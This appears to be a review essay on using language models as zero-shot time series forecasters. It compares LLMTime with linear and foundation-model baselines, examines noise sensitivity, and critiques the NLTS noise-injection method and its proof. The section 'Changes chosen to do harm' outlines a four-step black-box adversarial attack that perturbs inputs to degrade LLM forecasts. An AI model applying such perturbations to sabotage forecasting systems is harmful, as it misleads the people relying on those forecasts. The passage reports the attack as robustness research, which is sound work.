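In 2023, Gruver and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, used through LLMTime without fine-tuning, forecast as well as or better than purpose-built time series models trained on the data in question. They tested on eight series from the Darts software library, 19 datasets from the Monash archive, and five longer datasets known as the Informer benchmark, which cover electrical transformers (ETTm2), exchange rates, electricity, traffic and weather. LLMTime used the median of 20 sampled continuations as its forecast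 at each step, and had the lowest or second-lowest mean absolute error (MAE) on all three collections.

The claim was stronger for probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible values. Gruver and colleagues scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the share of sampled forecasts at or below z, y is the true value, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. If the true value is 12, a single forecast of 10 has a CRPS of 2, the same as its absolute error. Two samples at 10 and 14 have a CRPS of 1, because they spread the probability around the true value. On the Darts series, LLMTime had a clearly lower CRPS than the methods it was compared with.

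To check for memorisation, Gruver and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three series from after its training cutoff: traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC, and Turkish electricity use. It matched or beat the conventional models on the last 30 values of each. Three short series are a small test, but they make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of LLMTime's success.

The choice of baselines is a bigger weakness. On the Informer datasets, LLMTime was compared with four transformers, the newest from 2022, and was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others. Gruver and colleagues noted that simple linear models often beat deep learning on popular benchmarks, but they did not include one in this comparison. They tested only the last 96 or 192 steps of each series to limit the cost.

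### Linear models fitted to a single input

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, repeated the comparison with stronger baselines. They prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several LLaMA models, and took the median of five samples. The baselines were recent forecasting models trained on each full dataset, such as iTransformer and TimeMixer, and two linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, fitted only to the input sequence.

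A linear model calculates each forecast value as a weighted sum of past values. It can learn the weights from one sequence as follows:

1. Cut the input of I steps into overlapping windows of I′ + O′ steps.
2. Fit the weights so that the first I′ values of each window predict the last O′.
3. Apply the fitted model to the end of the input. If the forecast has to be longer than O′ steps, feed the first predictions back in and continue.

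With d parallel series, the number of windows is

K = d × (I − (I′ + O′) + 1)

A single series of 12 values gives seven windows when I′ = 4 and O′ = 2. Park and colleagues used I = 384 and I′ = O′ = 96 for ETTm2, which has seven series, so they had 7 × 193 = 1,351 windows.

The linear models and the recent models trained on full datasets had lower errors than the language models. The table shows the MAE on the last window of three datasets.

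| Method | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

In 2023, LLMTime was compared with older methods including ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network. In a later study, GPT-4o outperformed N-BEATS on all three datasets and ARIMA on two, so the two studies largely agree about these methods. But the later study also found that a linear model outperformed GPT-4o and was faster, even counting the time to train it.

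The comparison slightly favours the linear models, because they learn from all seven ETTm2 series at once while LLMTime forecasts each series separately. But this can't be the main reason for the gap, because the gap remained when Park and colleagues tested one variable per dataset and forecast across the whole test period instead of only the last window. In that test, GPT-4o's MAE on ETTm2 was 0.339, against 0.139 for RLinear-S, and both linear models also beat GPT-4o on exchange rates and weather.

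Changing the prompt did not close the gap either. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its error on ETTm2 to 0.282. The sampling settings mattered more. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the ETTm2 error from 0.232 to 0.526.

All these comparisons use MAE and MSE, so they don't show whether LLMTime's probabilistic forecasts, its strongest point in 2023, would also lose to a simple model.

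### Adding noise to the Monash series

Park and colleagues noticed that the datasets on which LLMTime did best contained little noise, so they added three kinds of noise to eight Monash series. Gaussian noise changes a value by a random amount, constant noise shifts it by a fixed amount, and "missing" noise replaces it with a constant such as zero. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE).

| Model | Clean | Gaussian | Change from clean to Gaussian | Constant | Missing |
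|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 0.922 | +11.7% | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | +5.4% | 0.785 | 0.912 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | −0.5% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 | +8.1% | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | +43.1% | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | +26.6% | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | −0.2% | 0.712 | 0.711 |
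| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0.720 | +0.2% | 0.717 | 0.744 |

On the clean series, GPT-4 had a lower MAE than either linear model. Its MSE was higher, at 0.953 against 0.889 for DLinear-S, so it probably made more large errors. With Gaussian noise, GPT-4 fell behind on both measures.

The linear models serve as a control. Trained on the same noisy inputs, they forecast almost as well as they did without noise, so the noise had not destroyed the information needed to forecast. One reason is that a weighted sum averages out independent noise. If a forecast is the plain average of 96 values, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the forecast has standard deviation σ/√96, or about a tenth of σ.

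LLaMA-2 7B is the exception among the language models. Gaussian noise barely changed its MAE and reduced its MSE from 1.537 to 1.409. It had the highest error of all on the clean series, so it may have had little accuracy to lose, but the other two kinds of noise did raise its MAE.

Sensitivity to noise therefore varies widely between models, but the smaller differences may be due to chance. There are only eight series, and Park and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the language models because repeated runs would have cost too much. LLaMA-3 8B's increase of 0.310 is much stronger evidence of sensitivity to noise than GPT-4's increase of 0.037, which is weak evidence on its own.

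Park and colleagues don't state how large the Gaussian noise was or how many values it affected, but another of their experiments suggests that it affected only some. They describe that experiment as replacing the entire original series with a sine wave. GPT-4o's MAE rose from 0.673 to 0.907, but DLinear-S's stayed at 0.706. No method could forecast a series that well from an unrelated sine wave, so some of the original values must have remained.

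The "missing" results use zeros in place of missing readings. Those zeros are false values, so the large losses in the last column show how the models respond to wrong data rather than incomplete data. LLMTime can instead mark a gap with the text "NaN" (not a number). Gruver and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 70B, given data marked this way, stayed competitive on CRPS with conventional methods that filled in the gaps.

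### Why small changes might matter so much

GPT-4 almost perfectly continued clean series generated by mathematical functions, such as a sine wave multiplied by a straight line. Its error rose sharply when Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. When values are written to three decimals, noise of that size typically changes the last digit by about one.

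They suggest that the cause is how numbers are encoded as tokens, which can magnify small numerical differences, as with 710 and 711 in GPT-3's tokenizer. Single-digit tokens reduce the problem but don't remove it, since 0.499 and 0.500 still differ in all three decimal places.

Park and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. If it is right, models that read single digits should lose less accuracy when the input is noisy. Their LLaMA results fit this prediction. LLaMA-2 reads single digits, and Gaussian noise changed the error of its two versions by −0.5% and +8%. LLaMA-3 reads groups of up to three digits, and the error of its two versions rose by 43% and 27%. But GPT-4 also groups digits in threes and its error rose by only 5%, and LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 differ in much more than their tokenizers. A cleaner test would give one model the same noisy series with the digits split in different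 ways, as Zheng and colleagues did for arithmetic.

Another possible explanation would apply to any tokenizer. Gruver and colleagues attribute LLMTime's success to language models' bias toward simple rules and repetition. A clean function follows an exact rule, but no simple rule fits a noisy series exactly. The model may continue the noise as though it were part of the pattern, or follow a wrong rule.

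However, noise doesn't always hide the rule behind a series. Gruver and colleagues generated a series from x + cos(x) with Gaussian noise of variance 0.05, then used a separate program to fit formulas of varying complexity to it. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations of the series from formulas that balanced fit and simplicity, rather than from those that followed the noise most closely. The experiment measured the probability of different continuations, not forecast accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the results of Park and colleagues.

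### Longer inputs and smoothing

A longer history should make it easier to separate the signal from the noise. Park and colleagues tested this on artificial series that combined several waves, giving the models between two and nine periods as input. The language models improved only slightly as the input grew, while DLinear-S improved a lot.

On real data, a longer input sometimes made GPT-4o's forecasts worse. Doubling the history from 384 to 768 steps raised its MAE from 0.232 to 0.330 on ETTm2 and from 0.188 to 0.208 on weather. Splitting the history into worked examples had mixed results. Going from one example to three reduced the error on ETTm2 from 0.293 to 0.256 but raised it on weather from 0.192 to 0.236.

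The other obvious remedy is to smooth the series before the model reads it. Park and colleagues tried two filters. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the nearest ones the most weight. An exponential moving average (EMA) uses only the past:

sₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)sₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the original value, sₜ is the smoothed value, and λ sets how quickly the average responds. With λ = 0.5, the series 10, 10, 20, 20 becomes 10, 10, 15, 17.5. The smoothed series lags behind the jump, so a model that reads it starts its forecast too low.

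| Model | Filter | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o | Gaussian | 0.200 | 0.372 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o | EMA | 0.250 | 0.362 | 0.181 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | None | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | Gaussian | 0.266 | 0.432 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | EMA | 0.243 | 0.377 | 0.169 |

Filtering reduced the MAE in six of the 12 comparisons, which is what we would expect if it had no real effect. A filtered language model beat a linear model only once, when GPT-4o with the Gaussian filter had a slightly lower MAE than DLinear-S on ETTm2, though not a lower MSE.

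Even the apparent improvements may be due to chance. Park and colleagues also varied top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. GPT-4o's MAE on ETTm2 was 0.282, 0.315, 0.232 and 0.283 for top-p values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. There is no obvious reason why 0.8 should be so much better than 0.5 and 1.0. If the difference comes from random variation between runs, that variation could also explain the smaller gain of 0.033 from the Gaussian filter.

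### Changes chosen to do harm

Random noise is a mild test, because the changes to different values partly cancel each other. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, looked for small changes that do as much damage as possible. Their attack needs no access to the weights or to the true future values:

1. Ask the model to forecast the original series and a slightly altered copy.
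2. Check how the alteration moved the forecast relative to a target of pure random noise.
3. Use the difference to estimate whether to raise or lower each value in order to bring the forecast closer to that target.
4. Change each value by a fixed small amount in that direction.

One study attacked LLMTime running on four language models, as well as systems trained on time series. The changes the attack made to the input generally did considerably more damage than random noise of the same size. Two conventional neural forecasters, trained on the full data, were less vulnerable overall. The attack only estimates the most harmful direction, so worse changes may exist.

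The changes were 2% of the dataset's mean, which is not always small compared with the fluctuations in the series. If a series has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a change of 2 is 0.4 standard deviations. A forecaster that relies on the fluctuations could reasonably respond to a change that large.

### Language models inside trained forecasters

Much of the debate about language models and forecasting concerns systems that train extra layers around a language model. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) studied three such systems: Time-LLM, which keeps its language model frozen, and OneFitsAll and CALF, which train small parts of theirs. They removed the language model or replaced it with a single small layer or block, trained each simplified version, and compared its errors with the original system's on 13 datasets.

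Two error measures per dataset gave 26 cases for each system. A simplified version was best in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts overstate the advantage of removing the language model, because the original had to beat three simplified versions each time. If all four versions were equally good, a simplified one would come first in about 19 or 20 cases. The OneFitsAll result suggests that the language model made no difference, while in Time-LLM it seems to have made forecasts somewhat worse. Random starting weights worked as well as weights trained on language, and shuffling the input series gave no evidence that skill with text sequences had transferred to time series.

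In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply that training on one dataset at a time hides the benefit of using a language model. They trained systems built around GPT-2 on 55 datasets together and tested them on seven others. In one version, GPT-2 stayed frozen while the layers around it learned to convert the time series into a form close to GPT-2's word embeddings.

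The version with a pretrained GPT-2 beat those with a randomly initialised GPT-2 or none on only six of the ten test sets from familiar sources, but on six of the seven unfamiliar datasets. The largest gain was on NASDAQ share data, where the distribution changes a great deal over time. The MSE there was 0.735 with GPT-2 and 1.854 without it. On one unfamiliar dataset, ZafNoo, removing GPT-2 reduced the MSE from 0.547 to 0.512.

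This is reasonable evidence that language training can help under distribution shift, at least in a system that has also learned from a large amount of numerical data. But part of the benefit may come from the text prompt, which gave the system a description of each dataset and its statistics. Forecasts were worse without this prompt, especially on unfamiliar data. Replacing GPT-2 with the stronger Qwen-3 did not consistently help.

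Neither study tests forecasting by prompting alone. Tan and colleagues therefore do not refute LLMTime, and the reply by Qiu and colleagues does not answer the objections of Park and colleagues.

### Newer models

Three studies from October 2026 tested much stronger language models without training them to forecast. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 the history of a series and asked them to forecast the next 30 to 900 steps. It compared their forecasts with those of other methods, including time-series foundation models, which are trained on many numerical series and can forecast new ones without further training.

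The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the history:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) × Σ |xₜ − xₜ₋ₘ| ]

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. Here, T is the length of the history and m is the length of a season. The table shows each method's MASE relative to that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test data, so a score above 1 means the method forecast worse than repeating the last season would have.

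| Method | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| TimesFM-3 (foundation model) | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |

Both language models did worse than the seasonal naive forecast beyond short horizons. Liu, Yan and colleagues kept only test windows on which the leading foundation models had large errors, so the windows were unusually difficult. That selection works against the foundation models, so it can't explain their lead.

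The language models could use information about the future. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given a structured description of coming trends and sudden changes, taken from the true future values, it improved from 0.953 to 0.565. It therefore seems weaker at predicting trends and changes from past values than at writing a plausible series once these are described.

In *ChronoScribe*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found a large gap. Their system uses a language model to interpret the request and Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, to make the forecast. Among eleven commercial language models that forecast directly, the lowest error was 2.0 to 2.7 times the system's, depending on the measure. The main test had only 460 items, not all of them forecasts, and all the prompts were in Chinese.

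Language models did much better in *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), where the prompt also includes covariates, which are other variables that influence the series, and their future values. The series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with known rules for how each covariate affects the result. The score, called skill, is the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last value. On point forecasts, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.0%, while the best foundation model scored 58.4%.

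The known rules may explain why the ranking reversed, since language models also did well on clean mathematical functions. But none of the three results comes from comparing a series with a noisier copy of itself, so they don't show whether newer models are less sensitive to noise than GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 were.

*WhatIf-Bench* includes a controlled covariate shift within the prompt. The future covariates repeat values from the history in half of the settings and go beyond the historical range in the other half, while the rule stays the same. Under this shift, Claude's skill fell from 84.8% to 50.3% and Gemini's from 84.3% to 42.6%. XGBoost, fitted to each history separately, fell from 65.0% to 6.7%. Claude's skill on the unfamiliar values rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past events in the prompt grew from one to 64. But when five covariates took unfamiliar values at once, its skill was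 only 19%, compared with 27% for the foundation model t0-gamma.

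## How is noise added to the input, and what gains are reported?

Park and colleagues found that adding noise to a time series made most frozen models forecast worse. Yin and colleagues report that their newer method, NLTS (noise-injected LLM for time series), improves forecasts by adding noise on purpose. They posted it as a preprint in December 2025 and published a revised version in July 2026.

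Researchers add noise when they train forecasting models because training on many slightly different copies of a series makes a model less likely to memorise its details. NLTS instead adds noise only when a frozen model makes a forecast, so the weights cannot adjust to it as they can during training.

### The procedure

NLTS is LLMTime with an extra step at the start:

1. Choose a noise level α and calculate σₓ, the standard deviation of the series.
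2. For each value xₜ, draw a random number εₜ from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α × σₓ, and add it: x̃ₜ = xₜ + εₜ.
3. Write the noisy series as text in LLMTime's format.
4. Have the frozen model continue the text.
5. Convert the continuation back to numbers.
6. Repeat to get several forecasts, and take their median at each future step.

The α in NLTS is the noise level. It is unrelated to the α that LLMTime uses for its rescaling percentile.

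Yin and colleagues illustrate the method with the series 46, 23, 12, 63, which has a standard deviation of 19.8. They add noise values of 0.074, −0.062, −0.125 and 0.161, about what α = 0.005 would produce. The first value becomes 46.074, or "4 6 0 7 4" in the prompt. NLTS does not remove the noise from the forecasts, because Yin and colleagues expect the model to ignore it.

Yin and colleagues do not make clear whether each repeat gets fresh noise. In their introduction, they describe generating "varied noisy instances" of the prompt, which implies new noise each time. But their algorithm adds noise only once, before the model makes any predictions. If each repeat gets fresh noise, taking the median limits the influence of any one random draw. If all the forecasts use the same noisy copy, they differ only because the model samples its tokens at random. LLMTime already takes the median of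 several such samples.

The formula and a table caption both refer to a median across time steps. This is probably a slip, because it would give one number for the whole forecast instead of one for each step.

### The milk example

Yin and colleagues print part of a prompt for monthly milk production, without noise and at two noise levels. At α = 0.005, "5 1 8 , 4 7 3 , 6 0 0" becomes "5 2 0 , 4 7 1 , 5 9 9". These are the first eight values without the spaces between digits:

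| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 518 | 473 | 600 | 626 | 741 | 692 | 600 | 534 |
| α = 0.005 | 520 | 471 | 599 | 626 | 740 | 691 | 603 | 535 |
| α = 0.05 | 527 | 484 | 616 | 634 | 743 | 690 | 608 | 528 |

The changes in the printed prompts only partly match the formula. Raising α from 0.005 to 0.05 should make them about ten times larger, but the root mean square change over the 24 printed values grows only 4.4 times, from 1.8 to 7.8.

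The prompt labelled α = 0.005 seems to contain noise closer to α = 0.01. The model's full history covers 134 months and has a standard deviation of about 151 in the units of the prompt. At α = 0.05, the noise should therefore have a standard deviation of 0.05 × 151 = 7.6, which agrees with the printed values. At α = 0.005, it should be 0.005 × 151 = 0.8, or about 0.9 after rounding to whole numbers, but the printed changes are twice that size. The mistake may affect only this example, since the printed prompt doesn't show what noise the experiments used.

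By the same calculation, the smallest noise level in the experiments, 0.001, would alter this prompt only slightly. The noise would have a standard deviation of 0.15, so only about one value in eight would change, almost always by 1.

### Why Yin and colleagues expect noise to help

The hypothesis behind adding noise is that a frozen model can rely too much on the exact digits in the prompt. Noise changes the digits but largely preserves trends and seasonal cycles, so the model should base its forecast more on those patterns.

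In the milk series, for example, the value 600 appears in months 3 and 7 before noise is added, followed by 626 the first time and 534 the second. A model that relied on exact matches could therefore predict 626 after month 7, although production was falling. Noise at α = 0.005 changes the two values to 599 and 603, which removes the exact match but keeps the yearly rise and fall. Yin and colleagues did not test whether models make this kind of mistake, but they offer a mathematical proof that noise reduces the error.

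They also compared the distributions of forecast and true values on two datasets, Traffic and ETTh2 (hourly data from an electrical transformer). The distributions were closer with noise than without, which they interpret as evidence of greater robustness. But this comparison ignores timing, so a forecast with all the right values in the wrong order would still match the true distribution perfectly.

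### Results on the benchmarks

Yin and colleagues tested NLTS on 21 series, including the eight Darts series and the three that Gruver and colleagues had used to check for memorisation. They compared it with LLMTime, with ARIMA and a Gaussian process model on the shorter series, and with neural networks trained to forecast. The table shows the MAE reported in the published version. The last column gives the best result from any method that doesn't use a language model.

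| Series | Steps ahead | LLMTime | NLTS | Reduction | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirPassengers | 29 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 41% | 0.060 (ARIMA) |
| AusBeer | 43 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 23% | 0.032 (ARIMA) |
| GasRateCO2 | 60 | 0.160 | 0.039 | 76% | 0.151 (ARIMA) |
| HeartRate | 180 | 0.157 | 0.057 | 64% | 0.162 (ARIMA) |
| MonthlyMilk | 34 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 58% | 0.060 (N-HiTS) |
| Sunspots | 141 | 0.208 | 0.166 | 20% | 0.176 (ARIMA) |
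| Wine | 36 | 0.086 | 0.067 | 22% | 0.087 (ARIMA) |
| Wooly | 24 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 23% | 0.088 (N-HiTS) |
| IstanbulTraffic | 30 | 0.330 | 0.094 | 72% | 0.304 (TCN) |
| TSMCStock | 30 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 13% | 0.018 (N-HiTS) |
| TurkeyPower | 30 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 28% | 0.046 (TCN) |
| Electricity | 96 | 0.127 | 0.076 | 40% | 0.208 (TimesNet) |
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.120 | 0.108 | 10% | 0.163 (iTransformer) |
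| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.148 | 0.134 | 9% | 0.324 (Autoformer) |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 22% | 0.044 (iTransformer) |
| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.142 | 0.077 | 46% | 0.117 (iTransformer) |
| Traffic | 96 | 0.069 | 0.027 | 61% | 0.213 (Autoformer) |
| Influenza-like illness | 24 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 5% | 0.486 (iTransformer) |
| Australian electricity | 336 | 0.196 | 0.136 | 31% | 0.454 (TimesNet) |
| Hourly traffic | 168 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 35% | 0.327 (TimesNet) |
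| US births | 30 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 3% | 0.289 (TimesNet) |

NLTS had the lowest MAE on all 21 series, with a median reduction of 28% compared with LLMTime. On the seven series from Electricity to influenza-like illness, Yin and colleagues also made longer forecasts, of 36 steps for influenza and 192 for the others, with reductions of about 15% to 37%. They report further gains on data that the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

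Noise accounts for only part of NLTS's lead over the other methods. LLMTime without noise beat all of them on 13 of the 21 series. On influenza-like illness, for example, almost all of the gap between NLTS and iTransformer existed before Yin and colleagues added noise. The comparison also leaves out the simple linear models that beat GPT-4o in Park and colleagues' experiments.

Some results changed a lot between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, Yin and colleagues reported MAEs for NLTS of 0.106 on GasRateCO2, 0.131 on HeartRate and 0.181 on IstanbulTraffic. The published errors are about half as large or less, although LLMTime's errors on these three series are the same in both versions. On ETTh2, the NLTS error rose from 0.117 to 0.134. The published text still describes the improvement on IstanbulTraffic as about 45%, which fits the preprint's numbers, but the published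 table implies 72%.

The description of how the noise level was chosen also changed. The preprint's main tables report the best result across noise levels, while the published version describes choosing the level by its performance on a separate validation portion of each dataset. That change can't explain the lower errors, because a level chosen on validation data can at most match the best level on the test data. The lower errors must come from something else, such as new runs or a different model.

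### Five noise levels

Yin and colleagues tried values of α from 0.001 to 0.05. The table shows the MAE of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on five series.

| α | Traffic | ETTh2 | AusBeer | GasRateCO2 | MonthlyMilk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.069 | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.160 | 0.062 |
| 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.146 | 0.024 | 0.150 | 0.058 |
| 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.124 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.138 | 0.021 | 0.106 | 0.042 |
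| 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.117 | 0.022 | 0.121 | 0.054 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.146 | 0.025 | 0.151 | 0.045 |

Every noise level reduced the MAE on every series. Yin and colleagues report the largest reduction, 60.48%, on Traffic at α = 0.02. They recommend levels between 0.005 and 0.02, and the lowest error for each series falls in that range. They suggest that higher levels start to distort the series.

No single noise level is best for all five series. α = 0.02 gave the lowest error on Traffic and ETTh2, but a higher error than α = 0.05 on MonthlyMilk. A user would have to find a suitable level for each new series.

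For GasRateCO2 and MonthlyMilk, the lowest errors here are 0.106 and 0.042, well above the 0.039 and 0.026 in the main results. Yin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Nine language models

They also tested nine language models on ETTh2. The table shows each model's MAE without noise and the reduction from adding noise. A negative reduction means the forecast got worse.

| Model | MAE without noise | α = 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
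|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.186 | 22.8% | −2.2% | 11.0% | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.148 | 1.4% | 3.1% | 6.8% | 20.9% | 1.8% |
| Moonshot-V1-8k | 0.114 | 12.5% | 9.2% | 25.4% | −3.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.084 | 4.7% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 26.9% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.095 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 23.1% | 25.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.176 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 13.7% | −4.0% | 16.0% |
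| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.065 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| GLM-4-Air | 0.128 | 14.7% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 45.1% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.355 | 8.8% | 12.6% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 29.3% |

Noise reduced the error in 42 of the 45 cases, but the pattern differs between models. As the noise increases, GPT-4's gain drops from 23% to below zero and then climbs to 29%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains 63% at the two lowest levels, but at α = 0.02, the best level for five of the other models, it does slightly worse than without noise. Yin and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the models' architecture, size and training data.

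Averaged over the nine models, the reduction is between 14% and 17% at every noise level, including 0.001 and 0.05, so the recommended range does about as well as the other levels.

The choice of model had a larger effect than the noise. DeepSeek-V3 gained almost nothing from noise, but its error without noise was already about as low as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's after noise reduced it by 63%. GPT-4's MAE at its best noise level was 0.132, which was worse than five of the other models without noise. Yin and colleagues left out newer and more advanced models because of their cost, so they don't show whether noise helps current ones.

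### Types of noise

Most of the experiments use Gaussian noise, which follows the usual bell curve. On ETTh2, Yin and colleagues also tried five other distributions:

| Noise | MAE without noise | Lowest MAE with noise | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.148 | 0.117 | 0.02 |
| Laplace | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.005 |
| Uniform | 0.173 | 0.119 | 0.02 |
| Geometric | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.02 |
| Gamma | 0.155 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
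| Beta | 0.172 | 0.124 | 0.001 |

Each type of noise reduced the error at all five levels. Yin and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise works best, but its lead over Laplace noise is only 0.001. The errors without noise should be the same for every noise type, so their spread of 0.026 shows how much results vary between runs.

Gamma, beta and geometric distributions never produce negative numbers, so noise drawn from them would push the whole series upwards unless the program first subtracted the noise's mean. The method requires noise with a mean of zero, but Yin and colleagues don't describe how they achieved this with these distributions.

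### Cost

Yin and colleagues tried between one and 20 runs per forecast and used ten in the main experiments as a compromise between accuracy and cost. They list GPT-4's prices as $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. One run with a 1,000-token prompt and a 250-token forecast therefore costs $0.03 + 0.25 × $0.06 = $0.045, and ten runs cost $0.45. The same ten runs cost about $0.02 with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and $0.72 with Claude 3 Opus.

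LLMTime also needs repeated samples, so most of this cost isn't specific to NLTS. The extra cost comes mainly from choosing α. Testing five noise levels and a version without noise on one validation forecast of the same size takes another 60 runs, or $2.70 with GPT-4. Fresh noise would also make each prompt different, so the model would have to process the whole history for every run, while LLMTime can draw all its samples from a single prompt.

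## Why could adding noise improve a forecast?

Adding noise can improve a forecast because averaging the forecasts from several noisy copies of a series smooths out some of the model's mistakes, although the averaging can also blur patterns that the model had right. Yin and colleagues explain the benefit differently, but they rely on an incorrect proof that noise reduces the error of any well-trained language model.

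### The proof

The second derivatives of a function of many variables form a square table called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and their sum is the Hessian's trace. At a peak that curves downwards in every direction, all the eigenvalues are negative.

Let x be the history of a series, f(x) the model's forecast, h(x) the correct value and Θ the model's weights. The proof has five steps:

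1. Assume that training has brought the weights to a peak of the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its training text. The Hessian with respect to the weights, H_Θ, then has only negative eigenvalues.
2. Add noise αε to the series and approximate the new forecast by f(x) + α ε·∇f(x) + (α²/2) εᵀH_x ε. Here H_x is the Hessian of the forecast with respect to the series.
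3. Average over the noise. The middle term disappears because the noise has mean zero, which leaves f(x) + (α²σ²/2) × trace(H_x).
4. Use the chain rule to write H_x = Jᵀ H_Θ J, where J contains the derivatives of the forecast with respect to the weights. Since H_Θ has only negative eigenvalues, the trace of H_x cannot be positive.
5. Subtract the correct value from both sides to get

E[f(x + αε) − h(x)] ≤ f(x) − h(x)

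The last line concerns the signed error, which is the forecast minus the truth. Yin and colleagues interpret it as a reduction in the expected error, but MAE and MSE measure the size of the error. Suppose the truth is 100 and the model forecasts 98 without noise and 95 on average with noise. The signed error falls from −2 to −5, as the inequality requires, but the squared error rises from 4 to 25.

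The correct value h(x) also appears on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. The inequality then reduces to the claim that noise never raises the average forecast, whatever the correct value is. If a model treats a series and its mirror image alike, reversing the sign of every value in the history reverses the sign of the forecast. If noise lowered the average forecast for one series, it would raise the average forecast for the other. For such a model, the inequality can therefore hold only if noise has no effect on the average forecast.

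Step 4 is a more basic mistake because the chain rule links derivatives when one quantity depends on another, but a frozen model's weights do not depend on the series. The two Hessians also describe different functions, one the probability of the training text and the other a forecast. They differ in size too, since with a history of 100 values, H_x is a 100-by-100 matrix, while Jᵀ H_Θ J is a single number for a single forecast.

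A model with one weight shows that the conclusion can be false even when training has worked perfectly. Let the model be f(x) = w x², and train it on data that follow y = 2x² exactly, with the usual squared-error form of the log-likelihood:

L(w) = −½ Σ (y − w x²)²

The second derivative with respect to w is −Σ x⁴, which is negative, so w = 2 is a strict peak and step 1 holds. But the second derivative of the forecast with respect to x is 2w = 4, which is positive. At x = 3 the model correctly forecasts 18, but adding noise with standard deviation 1 raises its average forecast to 2 × (9 + 1) = 20, which is 2 too high.

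Step 2 also has a problem, because it requires a forecast that changes smoothly with the series. LLMTime's encoding keeps a fixed number of digits, so all values within a small interval produce the same text. As the original series changes, the forecast therefore stays constant within each interval and may jump at the boundaries. Its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the approximation in step 3 gives zero effect from noise.

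### Are language models at a peak?

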